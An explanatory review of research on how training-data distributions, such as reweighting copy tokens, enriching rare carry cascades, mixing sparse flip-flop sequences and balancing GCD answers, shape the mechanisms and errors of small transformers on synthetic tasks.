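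Position is not always a shortcut, though. If a model has to copy `A B A C` and has just written an A, the next token could be B or C, and matching on A alone can't determine which. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) analyses this problem and how positional information can resolve it. In a model trained to copy strings of two symbols, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found some attention patterns anchored to fixed markers in the prompt and others that matched the local context. Making position useless in every training example might therefore remove information the intended rule needs.

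### Changing how often a language model is rewarded for copying

Ordinary text contains many repeated pairs of tokens, such as "the cat ... the cat", and an induction head helps predict the second token of a pair when the pair recurs. Wang and Murfet tested whether changing the weight of these predictions in the loss would change the heads that form. They trained a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text.

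They used susceptibilities, the measurement from their bracket experiment, to score how strongly each token engaged the induction heads. They then multiplied the loss on the highest-scoring tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, gave tokens with intermediate scores intermediate weights, and trained four models at each setting. A weight of 0 left the repeated text in the input but removed the training signal for predicting it.

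Induction heads were detected with the prefix-matching score. The model reads a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, and the score measures how much attention a head pays from each token in the second copy to the token that followed that token's first occurrence. Because the sequence is random, the head can't rely on familiar phrases.

| Weight on induction tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads formed |
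| 1 | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Heads formed earlier and had higher scores than at weight 1 |
| 4 | Heads formed earlier and had higher scores than at weight 1, and there were often three |

The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. This is better evidence of a changed mechanism than a lower loss would be, because the score measures what individual heads attend to. However, Wang and Murfet did not ablate the new heads to see how much the models depended on them. As a side effect, the intervention at weight 0 also somewhat changed the models' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

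Aoyama and colleagues got a compatible result by selecting text instead of reweighting it. They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens, varying the share of passages that contained naturally repeated pairs. A higher share produced stronger induction heads, and at 30% none formed. The share had no significant effect on when the heads began to form, only on how quickly they strengthened afterwards. This may still fit with heads appearing earlier in Wang and Murfet's work, since a head that strengthens faster reaches any given score sooner. In further experiments, Aoyama and colleagues found that formation depended on how often pairs repeated and how reliably the first token of a pair predicted the second.

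### Leaving out one combination of rules

A generator can show a model every component of a task and still omit one way of combining them. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested this with chains of two operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63. The seven operations included OR and XOR, which work on binary digits, and a right shift, which drops the last digit. Gray trained a small transformer on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs, with about 3,000 examples of each. The sampling made every operation equally common in each position, so their frequency alone didn't help predict the answer.

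The model gets five numbers, such as 9, 10, 6, 7 and 8, and must find which two operations turn the first three into the fourth. Here 9 XOR 10 is 3, and 3 OR 6 is 7. The model then writes out the first step and applies the second operation to that step's result and the last number, giving 3 OR 8 = 11. If XOR followed by OR is the held-out pair, the model has trained on both operations many times but never in this order.

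Accuracy on the seen pairs was between 88% and 94% whichever pair Gray held out, but accuracy on the missing pair varied widely:

| Held-out pair | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy with operation names only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 29.1% |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3% | 14.5% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2% | 6.1% |

These are averages over three training runs. For NAND followed by OR, the individual runs ranged from 37% to 79%. Across all 49 pairs, the average was 41.8% and the lowest result was 9.2%.

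Gray attributes the differences to how tightly the visible examples constrain the missing combination. XOR and OR share many algebraic relations with the other operations, so an error in how the model represents them tends to show up in the seen chains. A right shift discards information (both 6 and 7 become 3), so a model can represent it imprecisely and still fit most of the seen chains.

One of Gray's baselines complicates this explanation. It estimated a table for each operation from the seen chains, then tried every pair of operations. It reached at least 99% accuracy on the seven held-out pairs reported in detail, including 99.8% for right shift followed by XOR. The training data was therefore enough to recover the missing combination if the learner assumed that operations work the same way in any order. The transformer had to learn that from the examples, and the strength of the training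 signal seems a better explanation than missing information.

The right-hand column supports this reading. When the generator's answers named the operations but left out the intermediate numbers, accuracy on the missing pair fell by 21 to 44 percentage points. Writing out those numbers lets the loss directly penalise a mistake in the first operation.

Gray also checked how the model trained without XOR followed by OR produced its answers. Replacing the third and fourth numbers with values that fitted a different second operation usually changed the model's choice of that operation, as it should. Disabling one attention head reduced accuracy on the missing pair from 69% to 47% but lowered it by less than 2 points on the seen pairs, so testing only the seen pairs would have made that head look almost irrelevant.

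## Addition and one-bit memory: adding the rare long-range cases

Gray's generator left out one combination of operations. A generator that adds two random numbers can produce any sum, but sums in which a carry passes through many digits are so rare that a model can get them all wrong with almost no increase in its training loss.

### How far a carry travels

In column addition, two random digits sum to 10 or more with probability 0.45, and the column then always produces a carry. They sum to 8 or less with probability 0.45, and the column then never produces one. They sum to exactly 9 with probability 0.1, and the column then produces a carry only if it receives one.

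A carry can therefore cross several columns in a row if the digits in each sum to nine. The probability that one starts in the units column and crosses the next four columns is 0.45 × 0.1^4 = 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000. A tester would need about 67,000 random sums for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Language models normally write the leading digit first, so they have to work out such a carry before they write any of the digits it passes through. In 555 + 446, the units add up to 11 and the tens and hundreds to 9 each, so the carry from the units crosses both columns and the answer is 1001. If a model gives a column a carry only when the digits immediately to its right add up to 10 or more, the tens column gets its carry and becomes 0, but the hundreds column stays at 9 and the thousands column at 0. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports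 this answer, 0901, for a one-layer transformer.

A model can do better by checking more columns. A rule that checks k columns fails only when a carry crosses k nines in a row, which gives these error rates for random five-digit sums:

| Columns checked for a carry | Answer to 555 + 446 | Random five-digit sums it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0901 | 17.4% |
| 2 | 0001 | 1.35% |
| 3 | 1001 | 0.09% |
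| 4 | 1001 | 0.0045% |

Each extra column removes more than 90% of the remaining errors, so there is less and less to gain from adding the next one.

### A one-layer model that checks two columns

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) explains how a one-layer model with three attention heads adds five-digit numbers. The model handles each answer digit almost separately, one step before writing it. For a middle digit, one head adds the two digits in that column. A second head checks whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. The third checks whether the column after that produces a carry. Quirke and Barez believe that the feed-forward layer looks up the answer among the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations, but they did not test this step.

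Ablation experiments support this division of labour between the heads. On sums without carries, disabling the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. The model could solve 45 + 55, where the carry crosses one column, but had a high loss on 445 + 555, where the carry crosses two.

This account gives the model a two-column rule, which would answer 0001 to 555 + 446, while a one-column rule would answer 0901. The later paper's error count also favours the two-column rule. Its one-layer model got 12,621 of a million questions wrong. If those were random sums, the two-column rule would get about 13,500 wrong and the one-column rule about 174,000. The model may not follow either rule exactly, and Quirke and Barez did not work out how it computes the first two answer digits.

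### More cascades, or another layer

Quirke and Barez had already made cascades (carries that cross several columns) more common in the training data. Quirke and colleagues, in work revised in 2026, went further and built 60% of their data from known edge cases, leaving the rest random. For addition, their program picked a random subset of columns and changed one of the numbers so that those columns added to 9. If it picked each column with probability 1/2, a carry from the units would cross all four remaining columns in about 1 in 49 of the altered sums. For subtraction, the program produced more negative answers and more pairs of identical numbers.

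Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits and new examples at every step. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions. This standard is demanding for five-digit sums, because about 45 in a million random ones contain the full cascade. It is weaker for longer numbers. Only about three in a million random 13-digit sums have a carry that crosses six or more columns, so a model could fail all of those and still pass. However, they report that their models solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448, where the carry crosses nine columns.

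From the accurate models they derived an algorithm that can work from left to right. It gives each column a three-valued carry state:

- 1 if the digits add up to 10 or more, so the column certainly produces a carry
- 0 if they add up to 8 or less, so it certainly does not
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9.

The units column receives no carry, so its state is 0 even if its digits add up to 9. To combine the states of neighbouring columns, the algorithm keeps the left one unless it is U, in which case it takes the right one. In 555 + 446 the states are U, U and 1. Combining the hundreds and tens gives U, and combining that with the units gives 1, so the leading digit is 1. The hundreds and tens columns also receive a carry, which turns each 9 into a 0, giving 1001. Because the units state is never U, any uncertainty is resolved by the end of the question, before the model writes the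 answer.

Quirke and colleagues then searched the models for attention heads and feed-forward layers that could carry out each step, and used ablation to check that they mattered. All 27 accurate models that could add had a component for every required step, in an order that would work. The other two accurate models could only subtract. The 27 models differed in which head did which step and in how many backups they had.

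The search accepted only components that fitted the algorithm, so finding them is not enough to show that the models use it. Two further tests are more convincing. In a five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 components and set the rest to their average activations. This preserved 94% of the model's accuracy, while keeping a random set of the same size preserved none. Replacing the discarded activations with those from other inputs, a harsher test, preserved 62%. They also used activation patching on four models. Swapping in activations from a sum with a different deciding carry flipped the affected answer digit, while swaps between sums with the same carry did not. They found no single head that selects the column that decides the carry, and no single component was indispensable.

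The one comparison Quirke and colleagues report suggests that the improvement depended on the architecture, not just the enriched data. When they made cascades more common in the one-layer model's training data, it trained faster but its loss did not fall. Extra heads did not help either, nor did a second layer with only two heads per layer. The smallest change that worked was two layers with three heads each. With the same random seed and half as many training steps, this model reached a loss of 0.000000016, compared with 0.094 for the one-layer model, and made no errors in a million questions. One layer with three heads apparently lacks the capacity for long cascades, regardless of the training data.

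The paper reports no matched two-layer model trained without the enrichment, so it does not show that the accurate models needed it. Such a model might have learned the same algorithm more slowly, or it might have stopped at a rule that checks three or four columns and still scored above 99.9% on random five-digit sums. Elsewhere, the paper credits the enrichment with lowering the loss but gives no comparison to support this.

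The closest evidence comes from *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024), which trained models on ordinary sums of up to three digits with no enrichment. All of the two-layer models reached perfect accuracy, but none of the one-layer models did. In the two-layer models, disabling the final feed-forward layer mostly removed the carries. Accuracy on digits that needed a carry fell to 14% or less, and nearly all the wrong digits were exactly one too low. This suggests that a second layer can be enough when the data contains plenty of examples. But Kruthoff kept every total below 1,000, so a carry could cross only the tens column, which happens in several percent of such sums. The models also produced all the answer digits at once, so the result is weak evidence about rare cascades in a model that writes from left to right.

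More data might also replace enrichment. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) tested this indirectly by writing numbers in different bases, which changes how often a carry depends on another carry. It found that the amount of data a model needed varied with how often this happened and had little to do with the length of the input. The errors fell on long carry chains when the model had too little data, but it reached full accuracy in every base once it had enough.

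### Balancing carries, and writing the units first

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, balanced their data in two ways. If both numbers are random and below 1,000, only 0.01% of sums involve two one-digit numbers, or about one in a training set of 10,000. They instead included all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums. They also balanced the number of carries, with about 2,500 examples each for zero, one, two and three. Accuracy improved on all their tests compared with random sampling, which had done poorly even on two-digit sums.

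Balancing the number of carries is a milder change than it sounds, and it does not target cascades directly:

| Carries in a three-digit sum | Random sampling | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 25% |
| 1 | 36% | 25% |
| 2 | 34% | 25% |
| 3 | 14% | 25% |

The sum 666 + 666 has three carries, but each column produces its own, so a model can get it right by checking only one column for each carry. Only about 3% of sums with three carries have a carry that starts in the units column and passes through both other columns. If the sums within each group are otherwise random, balancing raises the number of sums with such a carry from about 45 to about 83 in 10,000.

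With the digits in the usual order, accuracy levelled off at a little over 85% even on balanced data. When Lee and colleagues had the model write the answer backwards, starting with the units, accuracy on the same balanced data rose to almost 100%, with most of the improvement coming between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples. In this order, the model needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that the model doesn't have to store that carry, because it can work it out from the previous column. If that column's digits add up to 9, a written 0 means the column received a carry and passes it on, while a written 9 means there was no carry. A cascade of any length therefore becomes a series of one-column steps, which the model practises often on ordinary sums.

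Later results fit this explanation. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sums of up to 16 digits, with the numbers and answers written units digit first. They then added sums one digit longer in each round, using the model's own answers as labels, and the model became nearly perfect on sums of up to 100 digits. This tested length, but even long random sums seldom contain long carry cascades. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models trained on random sums with reversed answers remained generally accurate on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. Their accuracy fell as the number of operands rose from two to four, which also makes the carries larger.

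Researchers still reweight training data when a task remains hard. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) used a training set of a million four-digit multiplications, skewed to include plenty of examples with each number of carries from zero to seven.

### Remembering one bit

The three-valued carry state is an example of a flip-flop, a more general one-bit memory. Going through the columns from right to left, we write a 1 to memory if the pair of digits adds up to 10 or more, write a 0 if it adds up to 8 or less, and leave the memory unchanged if it adds up to 9. The carry into any column is the last value written.

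Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, turned this into a task of its own. Each sequence consists of instructions (write, read or ignore), each followed by a bit:

`w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1`

The bit after a read must match the bit after the most recent write, and the bits after ignores are random distractions. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers and one head per layer has enough capacity to solve the task.

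Their generator produced sequences of 256 instructions, with 80% ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. To answer a read, a model can copy the stored bit from the last write or from any read after it, and in this data one of these is usually close by. Well into a sequence, the probability that the 50 instructions before a read are all ignores is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. Liu and colleagues therefore built a sparse test set with 98% ignores, where the same probability is 36%. They also built a dense test set with only 10% ignores, where the memory changes constantly and the model has to pick the latest write from many. The original generator could have produced every sequence in both sets.

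Apart from a few models that failed to train properly, the transformers made no errors on 1,000 ordinary test sequences. On the sparse and dense sets, most of them made occasional errors, and the error rate varied greatly between random seeds and even between checkpoints of the same run. A small LSTM, which handles a long gap by repeating the same update, made no errors in any of 100 runs, with less than 1% of the main transformer's parameters and a twentieth of the training.

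Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers to compare remedies:

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Train on an equal mix of moderate, sparse and dense sequences | Far fewer on all three kinds; none in 6 of 25 runs |
| 3 or 10 times as much training | Fewer on sparse sequences, more on dense ones |
| A larger or smaller model | No consistent trend |
| Randomly dropping half of the input features | About 100 times fewer on sparse sequences, but not zero |
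| A penalty on spread-out attention | About 10 times fewer, but not zero |

Adding the rare sequences worked best by a wide margin. More data from the original generator helped much less, because it contains the same tiny proportion of rare cases. (The moderate part of the mix has 90% ignores according to the main text, but 80% according to the appendix.)

Mixing in sparse and dense sequences also made the two difficult test sets in-distribution, so the lower error rates do not show that the models would handle other unusual patterns. Each difficult set contained about 350,000 reads, and a model with no errors on that many could still have an error rate of about 1 in 120,000. Nineteen of the 25 runs made errors even though they had trained on these kinds of sequences.

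The attention patterns also show that a model can use the right kind of mechanism and still fail. With the penalty on spread-out attention, some heads attended only to the most recent write, as in the textbook solution, but others attended just as sharply to the wrong write. Liu and colleagues also tested one small model on a sequence with only two writes that was much longer than those in its training data. Its attention was correct at first, then drifted towards recent tokens irrelevant to the stored bit. These observations come from models trained with and without the penalty, while the evidence for the models trained on the mixture is their error counts.

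Later papers try to explain why the most recent write is hard to find. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) showed that, with fixed numerical precision, ordinary attention is only as expressive as attention that always picks the leftmost match, whereas a flip-flop needs the rightmost one. This result concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't contradict the error-free runs at a fixed length. *TRA* (2025) attributes such failures to a conflict in ordinary attention between content and position information. *PaTH Attention* (2025) changes how the model represents position and proves that two layers can then solve the task almost perfectly up to any chosen length, if numerical precision grows slowly with that length. Like the LSTM result, this suggests that a better architecture could make the rare examples less necessary, though the proof shows only that good weights exist, not that training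 will find them.

### Counting instead of keeping track

A model can also fail because its method depends on a quantity that rarely takes certain values. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, studied this using parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The step-by-step method starts at "even" and switches whenever it reads a 1. A transformer can instead count all the 1s at once, using a head that spreads its attention evenly, and then use the feed-forward layer to compute whether the count is odd or even.

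They call this a shortcut because it needs far fewer layers than the string has bits. It gives the right answer whenever the feed-forward layer computes the parity of the count correctly, so it is not necessarily a shortcut in the usual sense. But the layer has to learn parity from examples, and random strings mostly cover a narrow range of counts. Among strings of 100 random bits, only about 1 in 31,000 has fewer than 30 or more than 70 ones. A model that has learned the parity of only the common counts will do almost perfectly on random strings but fail on strings that are mostly 0s or mostly 1s.

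The trained models behaved as this explanation predicts. Their accuracy depended on the number of 1s in the string, and it fell as the share of 1s moved away from the 50% they had trained on. These behavioural tests make counting a plausible explanation, but Liu and colleagues did not establish which computation each model used.

To fix this, they changed the training format instead of adding the rare counts. They trained transformers to write down the current state after each bit and biased the attention towards recent tokens. This turns parity into a series of local steps, much as writing the units first does for addition. Like LSTMs, these models kept perfect accuracy on parity both when the share of 1s changed and when the strings were longer than any in training.

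## Greatest common divisors: when balancing the answers helps and when it harms

In the bracket task, giving the two answers equal shares of the data stopped a constant answer from scoring well. But Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, tested fully equal shares on a task with a hundred common answers and found that they made the models worse on ordinary inputs.

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4. Charton trained four-layer transformers to find it for pairs of numbers up to a million. Each model read the digits of both numbers in a chosen base and wrote the digits of the GCD.

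### How often each answer comes up

If the generator picks both numbers uniformly at random, small GCDs dominate. A random number is a multiple of k with probability 1/k, so both numbers are multiples of k with probability 1/k². Their GCD is exactly k if they have no common factor left after dividing by k. The chance of this is essentially the same for every k, so the probability of GCD k is some constant divided by k². The probabilities have to add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, which gives

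P(GCD = k) = 6 / (π²k²).

About 61% of pairs have GCD 1, 15% have GCD 2, and only 0.006% have GCD 100. An epoch here is 300,000 new training pairs, so it includes about 18 with GCD 100.

Charton therefore measured both each model's accuracy on random pairs and how many of the GCDs from 1 to 100 it gets right. The second score uses a test set with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD. A model that always answers 1 is 61% accurate on random pairs but gets only one GCD right.

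### Sorting pairs by the divisors a model can detect

With uniformly drawn numbers in base 10, the best model reached 84.7% accuracy and a count of 13. The 13 GCDs were 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100, all products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of the base. A number's last digit shows whether 2 or 5 divides it, and its last two digits show whether 4 or 25 does. Divisibility by 3 or 7 depends on all the digits, and the model did not learn to detect it.

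The errors were just as regular. The model gave the same answer to nearly all pairs with the same GCD, and this answer was the largest of the 13 numbers that divides the true GCD. Applied to some small pairs, the rule gives:

| Pair | True GCD | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 12 | 4 | 4 (right) |
| 160 and 120 | 40 | 40 (right) |
| 7 and 14 | 7 | 1 (wrong) |
| 12 and 18 | 6 | 2 (wrong) |
| 60 and 90 | 30 | 10 (wrong) |

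Charton calls this a sieve. The model sorts pairs into groups by the common divisors it can detect and gives each group its most common answer. The pair 7 and 14 belongs to the group with no detectable common divisor, along with every pair whose GCD is 1, 3, 9, 11 and so on. In this group, 84% of the pairs have GCD 1, so 1 is the best single answer.

The sieve also predicts the accuracy. A base-10 model that detects all powers of 2 and 5 should be right on

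(6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625 + ...) = 84.4%

of random pairs, very close to the measured 84.7%. For base 15 the same calculation gives 71.2%, and the measured figure was 71.7%. Charton's own formula combines the primes incorrectly and gives 88.6% and 80.3%, so the sieve fits the results better than the paper suggests.

The remaining 16% of pairs are counterexamples to the sieve. This share is much larger than in the bracket data, so rarity can't fully explain the errors. A larger model didn't help. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3% with 300,000 parameters and 93.4% with 714 million. The base mattered far more. Base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, gave the highest count with uniformly drawn numbers, 38, while base 11 gave a count of 2 and an accuracy of 61.8%.

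Some models eventually learned to detect other primes. One base-1000 model had a count of 13 after 84 epochs, and its loss then stayed flat for about 100 more. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. Learning a new prime splits existing groups into multiples and non-multiples of that prime, so the model soon also got 6, 12, 15 and other multiples of 3 right, which raised its count to 22.

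### Changing the numbers and changing the answers

Charton varied two parts of the training distribution. The first was the size of the numbers. With uniform sampling, 90% of them are above 100,000. With log-uniform sampling, the generator picks the logarithm uniformly, so one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones. Log-uniform sampling does not make large GCDs more common.

The second was how often each answer appeared. The generator first picks a GCD from 1 to 100 and then a random pair with that GCD. In the log-uniform version, the probability of GCD k is proportional to 1/k, and in the uniform version all 100 are equally likely. Both are forms of class balancing.

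| Numbers | Answers | Count, base 10 | Count, base 1000 | Highest count in any base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Natural | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Uniform | Log-uniform | 14 | 31 | 62 |
| Log-uniform | Natural | 48 | 71 | 73 |
| Log-uniform | Log-uniform | 65 | 91 | 91 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 17 | 95 | 99 |

These are the best runs, and they vary in length. The 95 comes from a run that Charton describes in detail, but a separate comparison lists 71 for the same setting.

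In large bases, training with all answers equally common gives the highest counts but can leave accuracy on random pairs low. The base-1000 model with a count of 95 was right on only 43% of pairs with GCD 1, 74% of those with GCD 2 and 85% of those with GCD 3. Pairs with these three GCDs make up 83% of random pairs, so the model's accuracy on random pairs could have been at most about 60%, slightly worse than always answering 1. The base-1000 model trained on log-uniform numbers with the natural distribution of answers was 99.1% accurate. Making the answers log-uniform as well raised the count from 71 to 91 and lowered the accuracy only to 97.9%, which seems a good trade if large GCDs matter.

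Even this moderate balancing lowered accuracy in base 2 from 94.4% to 16.5%, because the model no longer saw enough pairs with GCD 1 to learn that answer. A lighter intervention replaced only 5% of the data with pairs whose GCDs were equally common. With it, a base-30 model reached a count of 25 in 30 epochs instead of 250, but in most of the larger bases the final count was lower than without it.

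### Why equal answers break the sieve

The group with no detectable common divisor shows what goes wrong. In base 10, it includes 40 of the GCDs from 1 to 100, and the model can't tell them apart. How common GCD 1 is within this group depends on how the generator picks the answers:

| Probability of GCD k | All pairs with GCD 1 | All pairs with GCD 100 | Share of the group with GCD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
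| Proportional to 1/k² (natural) | 61% | 0.006% | 84% |
| Proportional to 1/k (log-uniform) | 19% | 0.19% | 40% |
| Proportional to 1/√k | 5.4% | 0.54% | 13% |
| Equal | 1% | 1% | 2.5% |

When the answers are equally common, each of the 40 is right for 2.5% of the group, so predicting 1 gives no lower loss than predicting any of the others. Small changes in the weights then determine which answer the model gives most often. In one base-10 run, Charton recorded the model's main answer for this group at five successive epochs as 1, 19, 73, 7 and 13. Accuracy on random pairs at the first three was 81%, 6% and 4%.

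The count stayed at 14 or 15 over the same three epochs. A model gives one answer for each group, and that answer is right for exactly one GCD in the group, so the count equals the number of groups. The model was still sorting the pairs correctly, and only its answer for each group was changing. A designer who looked only at a class-balanced test set would have missed the change in answers.

A moderate skew avoids the problem because the smallest GCD in each group, the right default, is still the most common. It also gives the model far more examples of large GCDs. Log-uniform answers include 32 times as many pairs with GCD 100 as natural ones do. The skew can apparently be quite small, since the best models reached a count of 92 with probabilities proportional to 1/√k and log-uniform numbers.

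In larger bases, models trained on balanced answers progressed past this stage. As the base-1000 model learned to detect more primes, it stopped giving each group a single answer and began to spread its predictions over the group's members. It then learned individual GCDs, starting with the largest, which belong to the smallest groups. GCD 1 was the hardest, probably because recognising it means ruling out every other common divisor, and the model could no longer use 1 as a default.

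### Why the mismatch with the test data did no harm

Charton tested all the models on uniformly drawn numbers, including those trained on log-uniform ones. The models trained on log-uniform numbers did better, even though a mismatch between training and test data often lowers accuracy. Log-uniform sampling changes how often each size appears but still includes every size. About 1 in 36 pairs consists of two six-digit numbers, or some 8 million pairs over 1,000 epochs. The test for divisibility is also the same for large and small numbers, so what a model learns from easy pairs can carry over to harder ones.

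Charton's explanation is that small pairs, which a model can memorise, help it learn the harder ones. But both numbers are below 10 in 3% of the log-uniform examples, so the model sees the same few dozen pairs repeatedly. This makes it hard to separate the benefit of easy pairs from that of repetition. Later work suggests that repetition matters a lot. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained base-1000 models on 600 million uniformly drawn pairs and got an average count of 25. When they drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 50,000 pairs, so that the model saw each of these about 3,000 times, the average count rose to 67. The repeated pairs were no easier than the rest, and their GCDs had the natural frequencies.

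Charton and Kempe also tried choosing the repeated pairs more carefully, using four combinations of set size and repetition. Making the GCDs in the repeated set equally common lowered the count in all four. Making both the numbers and the GCDs log-uniform raised it in three and lowered it in one. These results fit Charton's, although Charton and Kempe conclude that choosing the pairs has at best a marginal effect compared with repeating them.

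### Evidence from outputs alone

The evidence for the sieve is that a few rules predict the model's answer to almost every pair, including the wrong answers, and explain why the count rises in steps. This is much stronger evidence than a high score, because few other methods would produce the same errors. But Charton did not ablate or patch any part of the models, so how they detect the divisors is still unknown.

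When Charton made the answers log-uniform in base 30, the model learned to detect 29 and 31. A number is divisible by 29 exactly when the sum of its base-30 digits is, and a similar test with alternating signs works for 31. The model may therefore have learned digit sums, but Charton did not check.

Researchers often look for such features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A successful probe would be weak evidence here. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* found that probes could predict a number's remainders on division by small powers of the base as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one, because the last few digits already determine those remainders. A probe that found divisibility by 2 or 5 in a base-10 model would therefore not show that the model had learned to compute it. A better test would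 be to patch the last digits' activations from one pair into another and check whether the answer changes as the sieve predicts.

Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, found a similar strategy in another task by withholding inputs. The models had to decide whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it, given its remainders on division by the first 100 primes. Always answering "squarefree" scores 61%, and the best model scored 70.6%. A model given only the remainders for 2 and 3 scored 70.1%, while one given only the remainders for the second hundred primes did no better than chance. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even ones are, so answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones scores 70.3%. These results show which information the models needed, but not how they computed their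 answers.

### Balancing in other arithmetic tasks

Two later studies changed the training frequencies in other tasks, with different results. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) trained models to compute the remainder when a^b is divided by c, with c up to 100. When a and b were drawn uniformly, making the answers equally common raised accuracy from 13% to 28%. When they were drawn log-uniformly, accuracy was 80% with the natural answer frequencies and 79% with equal ones. Balancing the answers therefore did not cause the collapse seen with GCDs, but the test set was balanced too, which would hide some of the damage. As in Charton's study, changing how the input numbers were drawn helped much more than balancing the answers.

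Balancing gave a much worse result in *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025). The task starts with an odd number n and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves that until it is odd. Starting from 7, the sequence is 7, 11, 17, 26, 13, so the answer is 13 after three steps up and one halving. Cases become half as common with each extra step up, and the models learned the short cases first. To give the long cases more weight, Charton and Narayanan drew the number of steps up, from 1 to 16, from either a uniform or a log-uniform distribution.

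Both changes ruined training in every odd base, although the log-uniform skew had worked very well for GCDs. The base-9 model fell from 83% to 0.1% with uniform steps and 0.3% with log-uniform ones. The paper suggests that models in odd bases need the natural skew to start learning at all. Most even-base models did somewhat worse with uniform steps and about as well as before with log-uniform ones, and a few improved slightly. The GCD explanation does not carry over directly, because the balancing here applied to a property of the input instead of the answer.

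## Paths in graphs: hard cases a model can solve and hard cases it cannot

Charton and Narayanan's odd-base models stopped learning when long cases became more common. Two studies of paths in graphs help explain when adding long cases helps and when it hurts. In one, small transformers learned to search reliably only after the designers added long searches to the training data, but in the other, they learned the intended rule only after the designers removed the longest paths.

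A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join pairs of them. A path leads from one vertex to another along the edges.

### How far ahead a model has to look

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used graphs whose edges run in one direction and never form a loop. The model reads a shuffled list of edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and has to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. Take a graph with these edges:

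```
start → A → B → goal
start → C → D → E
```

The correct answer is A. Searching one step ahead finds A and C, and searching two steps ahead finds B and D, but neither shows which branch leads to the goal. The search reaches the goal only at the third step, so this graph has a lookahead of 3. If the second branch ended at C, a model could reject it after one step as a dead end, and the lookahead would be 1. In general, the lookahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch from the start, whichever is shorter.

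The same task can be written in simple logic, where each edge becomes a sentence like "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" and a path becomes a proof. Saparov and colleagues repeated their training runs with such sentences and got similar results.

A model that searches only two steps ahead is using a shortcut. It solves every graph with a lookahead of 1 or 2 but has to guess on the rest, so the graphs with longer lookaheads are counterexamples to the shortcut.

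### Three generators for one task

The naïve generator lines up as many as 41 vertices and gives each one between one and four parents (vertices with an edge leading to it), chosen at random from those earlier in the line. It then picks a start and a goal with a path between them. Long searches are possible but rare, since the generator can produce any loop-free graph in which no vertex has more than four parents, but a random parent is, on average, about halfway back to the beginning of the line. Following one random parent after another from the 41st vertex to the first therefore takes only about four steps on average, and a long lookahead needs two long branches. Most examples have a lookahead of 1 or 2, the frequency falls exponentially after that, and Saparov and colleagues call lookaheads above 6 astronomically unlikely.

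The star generator places the start at the centre of several chains of equal length and the goal at the end of one of them. Long searches are common in this data, but every vertex outside the centre has exactly one parent, so a model could trace the path back from the goal without choosing between parents.

The balanced generator first picks a lookahead from 1 to 20, with each value equally likely. The maximum is 20 because a start and two branches of 20 vertices use all 41 vertices. The generator then builds a path of the chosen length to the goal and at least one wrong branch that is equally long or one step longer. At this stage, the start is always the only vertex without a parent, and every other vertex has exactly one. To remove these cues, the generator adds a chain leading into the start and some extra vertices with random parents and children.

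| Training graphs | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|
| Naïve | Low at larger lookaheads, including some that occurred in training, such as 5 |
| Star | Reasonable on balanced graphs, lower on naïve ones |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | Nearly perfect on all three kinds |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | Carries over to 13 and 14, but no further |

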